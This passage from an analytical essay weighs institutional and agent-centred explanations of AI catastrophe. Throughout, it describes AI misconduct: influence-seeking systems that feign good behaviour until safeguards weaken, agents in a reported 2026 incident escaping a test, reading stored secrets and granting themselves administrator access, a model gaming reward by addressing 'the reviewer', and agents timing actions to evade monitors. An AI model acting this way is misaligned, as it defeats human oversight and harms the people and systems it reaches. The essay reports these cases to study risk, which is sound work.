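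Kapoor and Narayanan therefore prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, to trying to stop powerful AI from spreading. A ban depends on a single barrier, and they expect freely available models to match the leading ones within months. Resilience spreads the defence across hospitals, power companies and laboratories that make DNA to order.

The best reply is that only a civilization that has survived its disasters can write their history, so the absence of an existential catastrophe from that history is weak evidence that one cannot happen. Many recoveries also depended on outside help. Australia's courts could correct its welfare department, and foreign aid helped West Germany rebuild, but there is no one outside humanity to help it recover. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the change in computer security was not painless and that governments have so far done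 little to build resilience. Their argument is better as advice than as a prediction that recovery will happen.

### Distraction and flattery

Some critics also object to the social effects of talking about extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, warn that a focus on extinction may keep people from dealing with the harm AI does to society today. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the ideas behind the pursuit of human-level AI descend from eugenics, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that hurt marginalized people. In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson objected to letting technologists alone decide which risks count. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. The story helps advertise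 the industry's product by suggesting that it is enormously powerful.

The claim that worrying about AI catastrophe distracts from present harms is partly testable. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured only opinion, so concern about catastrophe could still draw government spending or research funding away from present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor once believed that worrying about superintelligence distracts from present harms, but they have since rejected that view.

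The claim that AI could cause extinction can benefit a company and still be true, though flattery may explain why some executives make it. Some people also give something up to make it. Jacob Coxon, for example, publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

But Gebru and Torres also urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can develop safety procedures for a system only if they know what it is for. If that is right, a company cannot properly test a machine meant to do everything, which is a reason to worry more about such machines.

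### Choice and competition

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the belief that technology drives history while people merely adjust. In particular, they deny that AI is an agent that determines its own future. Laws and institutions will shape what AI does, just as they shaped who owned the power stations when electricity arrived.

These critics are probably right to reject determinism, but that rules out only the claim that catastrophe is certain. If people's choices shape the outcome, bad choices could still lead to catastrophe. Most careful arguments for existential risk are conditional anyway. Sienicki and Sienicki, for instance, do not assume that anyone will build human-level AI.

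Narayanan and Kapoor found that hospitals and courts had adopted machine learning very slowly, often because of concerns about safety. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster, argues that these are the most cautious institutions and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The group is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces. In a competitive market, slow average adoption offers limited reassurance, because caution in hospitals would not protect anyone from a reckless laboratory.

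### Probabilities without precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed objection in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to use records of similar past events, as insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from a physical model, as astronomers do for asteroid risk, but nobody has such a model of AI companies and governments. The third is personal judgment, which varies enormously. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong forecasting record. Even after months of discussion, a fairly high estimate from the first group was at least 100 times a fairly low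 one from the second.

A good track record is also not enough to show which forecasters to trust about rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. The error affects so few forecasts, and changes the score for each so little, that a standard scoring method would need about a hundred million forecasts to reveal it reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use such estimates to justify restricting AI development. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

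The AI Futures Project replies that the same objections apply to nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard as speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters have also differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Governments still prepare for nuclear war. The AI Futures Project also recalls that in early March 2020 some commentators thought a global pandemic too speculative to plan for because it required several unproven assumptions.

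*Dark Speculation* (2025) accepts that nobody can list all the events advanced AI might cause, let alone assign them probabilities. It proposes that analysts first write detailed disaster scenarios and then estimate the losses and probability of each. This makes the assumptions visible, but the final figures would still rest on judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 3% should not carry much authority, but not knowing the probability does not favour either side. They also write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, and one reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. A government that cannot tell whether the probability is 0.01% or 10% has reason to choose policies that work reasonably well in both cases.

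### The missing factor

Even if every reply succeeds, a gap remains between accident theory and an existential conclusion. Perrow, Vaughan and Sagan explain how disasters begin. For a disaster to become existential, humanity must also fail to recover from it:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given the catastrophe)

Suppose there is a 10% chance this century that AI contributes to a disaster that kills at least a billion people, and a 2% chance that humanity would never recover if that happened. The chance of an unrecoverable disaster is then 0.2%, or 1 in 500. If researchers discover that AI companies ignore warnings much more often than anyone thought, and the chance of the disaster doubles to 20%, the chance of an unrecoverable one doubles to 0.4%. But the 2% is a guess. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, the result lies between 1 in 50,000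 and 1 in 50. Even many more studies of NASA would barely narrow that range, because they concern only the chance that the disaster happens, not whether humanity would recover.

History gives some reason to think the second factor is small. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the 14th century, and European society survived. But most Europeans then grew food close to home, whereas a modern city depends on electricity, fuel and deliveries from around the world.

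The two factors may also share causes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions may prevent a catastrophe and organize the recovery. In the example, suppose the 20% is the average of two equally likely futures. Where institutions are strong, the chance of the disaster is 5% and the chance of no recovery is 0.1%. Where they are weak, the figures are 35% and 10%. The overall chance of a disaster without recovery is then about 1.75%, rather than the 1% obtained by multiplying the averages, because the disaster is most likely to strike the society least able to recover. Critics therefore cannot apply the recovery record of healthy societies to one whose institutions have already failed.

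The formula does not cover every case. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to recover, so the second factor would be 100%. Gradual disempowerment might involve no disaster at all.

### Is it consistent to stop short?

A critic can consistently accept Perrow's and Sagan's conclusions and still stop short of claiming existential risk. Their evidence supports claims about mass death but not extinction, and neither of them showed that survivors could not rebuild.

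Refusing to consider existential risk is harder to reconcile with the critics' own work. An accidental nuclear war has never happened, but Sagan spent years in the archives studying the risk of one, and Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear weapons. If a lack of precedent were enough to dismiss a danger, critics would have to dismiss these arguments too.

Perrow's reasoning also implies a limit to resilience. If accidents are unavoidable, preparing to recover from them makes sense only when they leave someone able to recover. Anyone who applied Perrow's reasoning about nuclear weapons to an AI system that seemed complex, tightly coupled and capable of irreversible harm would have to consider not building it. Kapoor and Narayanan can avoid this conclusion by denying that AI has those properties, but they would have to defend that claim for each new system.

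Some writers do use sociotechnical methods to study existential risk. Kasirzadeh describes existential outcomes that require no AI system to seek power, as do Kulveit and colleagues. *Engineering a Safer World*, a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on Leveson's work, treats loss of control over AI as a vicious cycle that unfolds over time, not a single decisive moment. Sienicki and Sienicki include organizational failure and competition among their possible routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Writers on both sides of this division have also worked together. *Unsafe at any AUC* rejected the question, but one of its four authors, Andrew Smart, had earlier written with Kasirzadeh on how to explain AI's harms by social structure.

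## How weakened institutions could enable misaligned AI agents

In some accounts of AI catastrophe, called hybrid pathways, the disaster requires both a failing institution and a misaligned AI agent. Suppose a company's new agent would copy itself to outside servers if it got the chance. A careful company would probably discover this in testing and retrain the agent. A careless company might miss it, though its carelessness would do no harm if the agent had no such tendency. In a hybrid pathway, the agents could still be at work after the disaster, which is one answer to critics who ask why humanity would not recover.

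### Christiano's two-part scenario

*What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, was probably the first full statement of a hybrid pathway. Christiano doubted the familiar picture of one malicious system surprising its creators, and described failure in two parts.

In the first part, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure. Police can count reported crimes more easily than prevented ones, so a police force that relies on AI might eventually improve its figures by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Later the systems become too complicated for people to correct without help, so people use more AI, which again pursues something measurable. People do get richer for a time, experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, and a country that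 slows down falls behind the others.

The second part of Christiano's account is about systems that seek influence. Suppose one AI system does its job because that is its goal, and another does the same job to gain influence. Both score equally well in training, so developers cannot tell them apart by their scores. Testing for good behaviour may not help, since appearing well behaved is also a good way to gain influence. Influence-seeking systems cooperate as long as society could recover from their failure. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, they have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards than from cooperating. Christiano expected them to stop cooperating during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when a few failures would set off others. It could also happen quietly, for example if a military leader gave an order and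 found that the automated forces ignored it.

The gradual weakening of institutions leaves them vulnerable to a sudden failure. By the time AI systems stop cooperating, people depend on them too much to switch them off and no longer understand them well enough to know which ones to trust. People have also automated the checks, so the software that should catch influence-seeking systems may be seeking influence itself. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sees a similar pattern in the Flash Crash, when markets collapsed within minutes after a years-long move to automated trading.

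Both parts of the story involve misalignment. In the words of a LessWrong post's title, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. They are capable planners pursuing the wrong measure, though the first part is easy to confuse with gradual disempowerment by AI systems that do what their owners ask.

The weakest premise is that training will often produce influence-seeking systems. Christiano said he did not know how often it would. One reason to expect such systems is that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence. But developers improve systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it could plan well enough to benefit from pretending to.

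### Vulnerability and a trigger

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) state the idea more generally. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. A malfunction must then trigger the loss of control, and it would do little harm without the vulnerability. They expect economic and military competition to create this state, and they think most paths from it lead to a loss of control because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction.

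That last step needs more support, since most malfunctions are harmless. In one of their examples, older language models answered a question about a strange string of letters by explaining the word "distribute". To cause a catastrophe, a malfunctioning system would have to keep using its powers harmfully while people tried to stop it. A random fault could make it do that, and the result would be closer to one of Perrow's accidents. A misaligned agent that plans around obstacles seems much more likely to do it.

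### Four routes

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop in which people sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They also count it as a loss of control when parts of a system pursue goals that conflict with those of the whole. In a hybrid pathway, an agent's goals conflict with those of the people in charge, and the loop is too weak to correct the agent.

Competition can weaken people's ability to notice problems. If a rival announces a stronger model, a company might cut its safety test from 1,000 trial runs to 250 to release its own model sooner. An agent that does something dangerous in one run out of 500 has about an 86% chance of doing so at least once in the full test, but only 39% in the short one. If the short test misses the behaviour and the company releases the agent, the behaviour may first appear after customers have connected the agent to their systems,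 where it can do damage. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call competition a "risk amplifier" because it makes every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

Dependence can make people unwilling to intervene. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* includes a pathway in which people deliberately put highly capable AI in charge of critical systems and then lose control of them. Suppose a power company has replaced most of its control room with agents, and engineers notice a strange pattern in the agents' commands. Switching the agents off for a week would cost $50 million. The engineers think there is a 1% chance of a failure that would cost the company $2 billion, an expected loss of $20 million, so managers leave the agents running. If the failure would also do $10 billion of damage to customers, the total expected loss is $120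 million, and the managers should have switched the agents off. The company keeps waiting, and each year fewer of its staff can run the grid by hand. If the agents are misaligned, they stay in control of the grid until the company can no longer take it back.

When people lose skills, they may see what an agent is doing and still not know what to do about it. The evidence that professionals are already losing skills to AI is mixed, but a company could lose expertise without anyone forgetting anything. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano pointed out that people now have to understand a field fairly well to use AI in it, and that AI may take over the job of understanding it too. A company whose last experts have retired would then ask one AI to review another's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI writes, defends and tests,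 cites evidence that AI judges favour models that resemble them. A harmful design could pass every review, and nobody at the company could say what was wrong with it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a similar failure among its roughly 30 types of scenario: an overseer observes an AI system accurately but does not recognize what it is doing as a threat.

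A crisis can interrupt every stage of oversight at once. During a war or a large cyberattack, the people who would investigate a misbehaving agent have more urgent work, and emergency rules may let agents act without approval. An agent that a government would normally stop within a day might have weeks to gain access to other systems. Chin's account of gradual loss of control, like Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, ends with a critical event of this kind. Chin also describes how separate dangers could combine, for instance if an AI race led an authoritarian government to use AI to attack another country's autonomous weapons. Chin gives no probabilities for these pathways. A crisis can also make people more alert and give governments extra powers, so this route is probably the hardest to predict.

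### Safeguards that fail together

Several safeguards protect people much better than one, but only if they tend to fail at different times. Suppose a company tests an agent before release, uses software to monitor it at work, and has a person review its most important actions. If each safeguard misses a dangerous agent 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three miss it in one case out of 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

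Suppose a deadline puts all three under pressure in 2% of cases, and each then fails 50% of the time. For each one's average failure rate to remain 10%, it must fail about 9.2% of the time in the other cases.

| | Share of cases | Each safeguard fails | All three fail | Joint failures per 1,000 cases overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared pressure | 98% | 9.2% | 0.08% | 0.8 |
| Shared pressure | 2% | 50% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
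| All cases | 100% | 10% | 0.33% | 3.3 |

All three safeguards now fail together in about 3.3 of every 1,000 cases, although each is as reliable on average as before. About three-quarters of these joint failures occur in the 2% of cases under pressure. An inspector who tested the safeguards separately on an ordinary day would find nothing unusual.

A fourth safeguard that weakens under the same pressure would reduce joint failures to about 1.3 in 1,000. One that still failed only 10% of the time under pressure would reduce them to about 0.3 in 1,000. A company therefore gains more from a check unaffected by its deadlines than from another like the existing ones.

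Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods for aligning AI. They compare seven methods with seven conditions under which a method might fail. By their analysis, three of the cheapest methods, which train a model on human ratings, AI ratings, or guidance from a weaker supervisor, share five of the seven conditions. For example, all three could fail if a model only pretends to be aligned, or if judging its work is not much easier than doing it. Methods that fail under different conditions tend to cost more or produce less capable systems, and Dung and Mai doubt that competing companies would accept this. If they are right, competition both shortens safety tests and pushes companies toward safeguards that could fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it relies on theoretical argument.

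Some experimental evidence for correlated failure comes from ordinary software. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed together more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a recent repeat of the experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which five coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the original program. Many of the failures again coincided. The paper also cites research showing that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. A company that replaced its three safeguards with three AI systems might therefore have fewer failures in total but more simultaneous ones.

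### Safeguards inside AI companies

AI companies often use their own models with fewer safeguards than their customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can edit experimental code or start training runs. Some of this is reasonable, since employees are not anonymous and a company cannot measure how well a model hacks if a filter blocks every attempt. But a company that removes one safeguard for a test has to rely more on the others. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said internal models may not have had much safety testing either. Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the 2026 incidents, but did not say which.

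Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how such safeguards weaken. In its hacking tests, the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test environment. It had also created training environments, the tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them. The backlog strained both its automated checks and the staff who ruled on each warning, much like the shared pressure in the calculation. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. When Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month in April, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

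Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. If leaders can overrule the group, it may fail just when a deadline has already weakened the other safeguards.

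Other changes have strengthened safeguards. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused its riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents, and built software that blocks attempts to escape a test before they take effect. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a method for periodically assessing a whole company, including the agents it uses internally, instead of one model at its release. METR thinks this is a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk.

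The law has also begun to cover internal use. Kwon and Casper report that California requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, and that both states require quarterly summaries of internal use. But neither law provides for independent verification, so regulators must largely trust what companies tell them. An outside auditor could check those reports. The auditor could also be the fourth safeguard in the calculation, one that keeps working under pressure, but only if the company cannot replace an auditor who delays a release.

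These improvements may still be too slow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment. Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can control the "capability–control gap". They warn that a growing gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may be stronger than needed. They also warn that there is no common unit for measuring capability and control.

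### A distinct risk or two uncertain ones?

A sceptic could object that a hybrid pathway requires two uncertain claims to be true, so it is less likely than either claim alone. If there is a 20% chance of badly weakened institutions and a 20% chance of dangerously misaligned agents, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 4%. The added detail makes the story more convincing even though it lowers the probability. Sienicki and Sienicki's illustrative sequence is even longer, with failures of alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and finally recovery.

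Weakened institutions and misaligned agents are probably not independent, however, because poor quality control can also produce misaligned agents. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. In the example above, if half of all weakened institutions produced misaligned agents and the overall chance of such agents stayed at 20%, the chance of both would be 10% instead of 4%. The experiment deliberately used flawed environments, so it shows that carelessness can cause misalignment but does not measure how often this happens.

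Agents may also be able to choose when to act. A random fault would get past all three safeguards in the earlier calculation about 3.3 times in 1,000. An agent that could recognize and wait for a period of shared pressure would get past them 125 times in 1,000, almost 40 times as often. This is the strongest reason to treat the combination as a risk of its own, because the average reliability of the safeguards would then be a poor measure of the danger. Nothing published about the July 2026 incident suggests that those agents timed their actions this way.

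Hybrid pathways, in which weakened institutions enable misaligned agents, pose a distinct risk only with agents that strong institutions could stop but weak ones could not. A less capable agent could not do catastrophic harm even at a careless company, and a sufficiently powerful one might defeat a careful company's safeguards. Nobody knows how wide the range between them is, and better AI or better institutions would change its limits.

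### When agents weaken institutions

Misaligned AI agents can also weaken institutions. Stix and colleagues argue that a state of vulnerability can arise either because people give AI too much access or because the AI system creates the vulnerability itself, for example by exploiting a security flaw or persuading poorly informed users to grant it more permissions. Christiano compared society's checks to an immune system and feared that an influence-seeking system could outthink these checks and even take them over once people had automated them.

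Anthropic saw a very mild version of this problem in February 2026 while training Mythos Preview. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task had never mentioned one. It also added many caveats to its answers to score higher on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff noticed, went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environments. If the notes had worked, the model would have earned rewards for influencing its judges, and further training would have strengthened the habit.

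More capable agents could affect institutions in ways that are harder to notice. A finance ministry might use an agent to find savings, and the agent might learn that officials accept more of its proposals when fewer auditors read them. It could then recommend a small cut to the audit office every year, each time with a reasonable argument. A human official might have proposed the same cuts, so the cuts alone would not prove that anything was wrong. The misalignment would become clear if a minister tried to restore the office's budget and the agent kept finding reasons to spend the money elsewhere, instead of helping to work out the cost as an aligned agent would.

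## Whether the two kinds of explanation compete

If a catastrophe can require both a failing institution and a misaligned agent, explaining it by the institution's failure does not rule out explaining it by the agent's misalignment. Yet sociotechnical and agent-centred writers often argue as if one side must be wrong. We can settle part of this dispute by asking, for each past case, what would have happened with better machines or a more attentive organization.

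### The cases compared

| Case | What interacted | How fast | Earlier warning | What stopped the harm | How large it could have become |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A stuck valve, a misleading light and training to watch the wrong gauge | Hours | A very similar accident at Davis-Besse | Someone closed a backup valve, and the crew later restored cooling | A radioactive release across a region |
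| Challenger, 1986 | Eroding seals, cold weather and pressure to launch | Years of damage, then 73 seconds | Damaged seals from 1981, and engineers' objections | Nothing | The loss of the crew, as happened |
| Nuclear false alarm, June 1980 | A failing chip, a test message that looked like a warning, and orders to alert the bombers | Minutes | The false alarm of November 1979 | Officers compared the display with the sensors | Nuclear war and billions of deaths |
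| Flash Crash, 2010 | A selling program, fast traders and linked markets | Minutes | A shortage of buyers that afternoon | A five-second pause and returning buyers | A financial crisis |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | An averaging rule, savings targets and people who had to disprove their debts | Years | Legal advice from 2014 | Court cases | False debts for most recipients with irregular pay |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | AI agents, a poorly isolated test and alerts that nobody connected | Weeks of signs, then days | Signs from late May | Hugging Face locked out the last agents | Unclear |

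The speed of a failure had little to do with how much harm it could do. The Flash Crash and the false alarm both took minutes, but only the false alarm could have killed billions, by setting off a nuclear war. Where something stopped the harm, it usually came from outside the part that was failing, as with the exchange's computer, the Australian courts and the sensors that bypassed NORAD's faulty equipment.

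The possible harm from the Hugging Face attack is the hardest to bound. According to Fortune, the agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or two to three a minute. Most failed, but Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. On 19 July they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud. Agents that used such access to interfere with the monitoring might have been much harder to stop. Hugging Face had weaknesses too. The main break-in began on a Saturday, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) promises that serious alerts will now reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

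### Two counterfactual tests

The "machine test" is whether the harm would have occurred if every machine had done what its designers intended, and the "warning test" is whether it would have occurred if the organization had acted on its warnings. A case is technical if only machines working as intended would have prevented the harm, institutional if only acting on the warnings would have, and joint if either would have been enough, since the harm then needed both failures.

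| Case | Harm if the machines had worked as intended? | Harm if the organization had acted on its warnings? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | No, the valve would have closed | Probably not | Joint |
| Challenger | No, the seals would have held | No | Joint |
| Bomber alert, 3 June 1980 | No | Probably, since the earlier alarm had a different cause | Technical |
| Bomber alert, 6 June 1980 | No | No, officers already knew about the false messages | Joint |
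| Flash Crash | Probably | Probably, since nobody had a clear warning | Neither |
| Robodebt | Yes | No | Institutional |
| Hugging Face | No | Probably not | Joint |

The Flash Crash fits none of the three categories. The trading programs followed their rules, and no organization had ignored a specific warning. It is the closest of these cases to Perrow's idea of an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

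Its result also depends on what counts as an intention, since Waddell & Reed chose the pace of selling but presumably not the collapse. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that people can call almost any harmful result "unintended" afterwards. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later caused severe harm, judging only by results would make that system misaligned. He therefore wants systems judged against intentions fixed in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what was knowable at the time. The selling program passes by that standard, but OpenAI's agents fail because OpenAI had intended each of them to work alone and without internet access.

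Both tests are somewhat easy to pass. A perfect machine would prevent nearly any accident that involves a broken part, and an investigator can nearly always find a warning in hindsight. The machine test also doesn't distinguish a worn seal from a scheming agent. The Hugging Face case is the only one in which machines departed from their designers' intentions by pursuing an aim of their own, so the older cases provide very little evidence about how common or dangerous such aims will be.

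### Causes at different levels

When a harm needed two causes, it makes no sense to ask which one produced more of it, just as it makes no sense to ask how much of a field's area comes from its length rather than its width. This applies to the Hugging Face attack if it needed both misaligned agents and neglected warnings.

Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning, which points to several causes. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Its willingness to continue was misalignment, but OpenAI had set the task and failed to keep the agents apart, and the example of other agents seems to have helped persuade this one. Axios reports a related case from 19 July, in which a second model found a signing key left by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access. An investigator who examined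 either model alone would have missed how the access passed between them.

Großmann argues more generally that alignment at one level does not guarantee alignment at the next. Well-aligned agents can form a harmful group, and a well-aligned group can still do harm once it has to deal with markets, governments and changing incentives. He concludes that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures and cannot replace them.

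The gradual disempowerment scenario is the clearest example of an explanation that draws on both supposedly separate kinds. Kulveit and colleagues work on AI safety and reach an existential conclusion, but they explain the danger in terms of wages, taxes and elections. They also apply the word "aligned" to institutions as well as machines. They call an economy or a state "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want, so an economy can be misaligned without having a mind or a plan.

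This argument refutes the claim that a catastrophe must have either an institutional cause or a technical one, but not both. It is rather easy to make, though, since every large event has causes at several levels. An engineer deciding what to change, or a government deciding what to fund, also needs to know which cause is easier to remove and whether removing it will still work with stronger AI.

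### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by experts for governments, distinguishes two ways people could lose control of AI. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly, or they stop checking because they trust the systems. Competition may push them to delegate more than they would like. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down.

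Passive loss of control is close to what sociotechnical writers describe, and active loss of control is close to the agent-centred account. The categories do not match exactly, because a person could also deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control, which would be misuse.

The report defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it if it misbehaves. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's staff could still have halted the test, but they let it continue while agents were getting around their restrictions. The incident therefore had elements of both kinds. It was not a full loss of control by the report's definition, which requires that people have no clear way to regain it.

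Both editions of the report focus mostly on active loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the passive kind in a footnote and discusses similar cases partly in a separate section on human autonomy. Yet its account of the active kind also depends on institutions. An AI system can escape control only if it has the necessary abilities and a tendency to use them harmfully, and if people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The danger of that setting depends on how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. Companies and governments decide all of this, often under commercial pressure.

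The distinction is useful because a test for one kind of problem can miss the other. For example, a laboratory may find no sign that a model deceives its overseers but fail to notice that the overseers have stopped reading the model's work.

### Joining the research traditions

Researchers who study AI's present social harms usually call their field AI ethics, while those who study misaligned systems usually belong to AI safety. This split does not quite match the division between sociotechnical and agent-centred accounts. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both fields partly to older work, including the safety research of Perrow and Rasmussen, and finds that AI safety has widened, in response to its critics, to cover system safety and governance.

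Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics still work mostly apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. But Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. The subjects may therefore be less separate than the groups of people who write together.

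*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how they treat the other field. It classed 95.4% as disengaged, but most of these were probably about something else, since a paper that never mentions the other field counts as disengaged. Only 32 papers mainly attacked the other side, and 59 tried to connect the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for more joint work on shared problems, such as how to make AI systems transparent, but they do not ask the fields to merge, because separate groups with different assumptions may notice different things.

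*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, published in June 2026, shows what joint work can find. It applied hazard analysis from older industries to a typical AI company that uses coding agents internally, modeled on what such companies had published. The published rules specified who could expand an agent's use, but not who could restrict or pause it. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed this weakness. A company may have given someone that authority without saying so publicly, but OpenAI did not clarify who can stop a run until after the Hugging Face attack.

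### Could good institutions contain much more capable agents?

Cooperation between the fields leaves open how much good organization can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that an AI system will need greater abilities to undermine safeguards if they improve, and that AI may help improve them. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes further and proposes rules and penalties that would make harmful cooperation between agents unprofitable, whatever their private goals.

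Penalties work only if someone catches the offender. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by cheating and loses 100 if caught. With a 20% chance of detection, it loses 10 points on average by cheating. If a more capable agent can reduce that chance to 5%, it gains 5 points on average, and the same penalty no longer deters it. Agent-centred writers expect capable agents to find such gaps faster than institutions close them. Großmann cites mathematical results that support part of this worry by showing that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently powerful system, whether an action will cause harm. But these results concern the worst case, and a company can still restrict a particular agent to actions the company can check.

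Researchers could compare an ordinary laboratory with a very careful one as agents improve. Suppose that in 1,000 trials at each, today's agents escape 20 times from the ordinary laboratory and once from the careful one. If later agents escape 200 times and 10 times respectively, good organization still prevents 95% of escapes, which favours the sociotechnical explanation. If they instead escape 200 times and 150 times, it prevents only 25%, which favours the agent-centred explanation. The trials would have to look real, because an agent that recognized a test might behave well until it was over.

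### Would aligned AI be enough?

Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not prevent disempowerment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that those who put gaining power first will probably take influence from those who do not, and that this may lead to catastrophe even if AI is aligned.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that the most convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or leave a few people in charge. It also argues that AI is unlikely to stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies would have millions of AI systems work on alignment. Those systems would either steadily improve it or be misaligned enough to obstruct the work, in which case the danger would again come from AI agents. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could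 be good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

This argument becomes circular if every bad outcome is taken as proof that the AI was not really aligned. To avoid this, both sides would have to agree beforehand on what an aligned assistant should do, then watch what happens when leaders have one. For example, a minister might plan to automate the tax office, and a well-tested assistant might warn that the government could not take the work back after ten years. If ministers usually respond to such warnings by keeping enough trained staff, aligned AI looks much more protective than Kulveit and colleagues expect. If ministers understand the warnings but go ahead because rival countries are doing so, Kulveit and colleagues are probably right. Jedlička would also want to know whether voters and workers forced a change of plan.

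### Where should the next dollar or law go?

Two causes can both be real, and work on them can still compete for the same budget. Roytburg and Miller call safety and ethics complementary fields, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide between them as partly a struggle over attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding.

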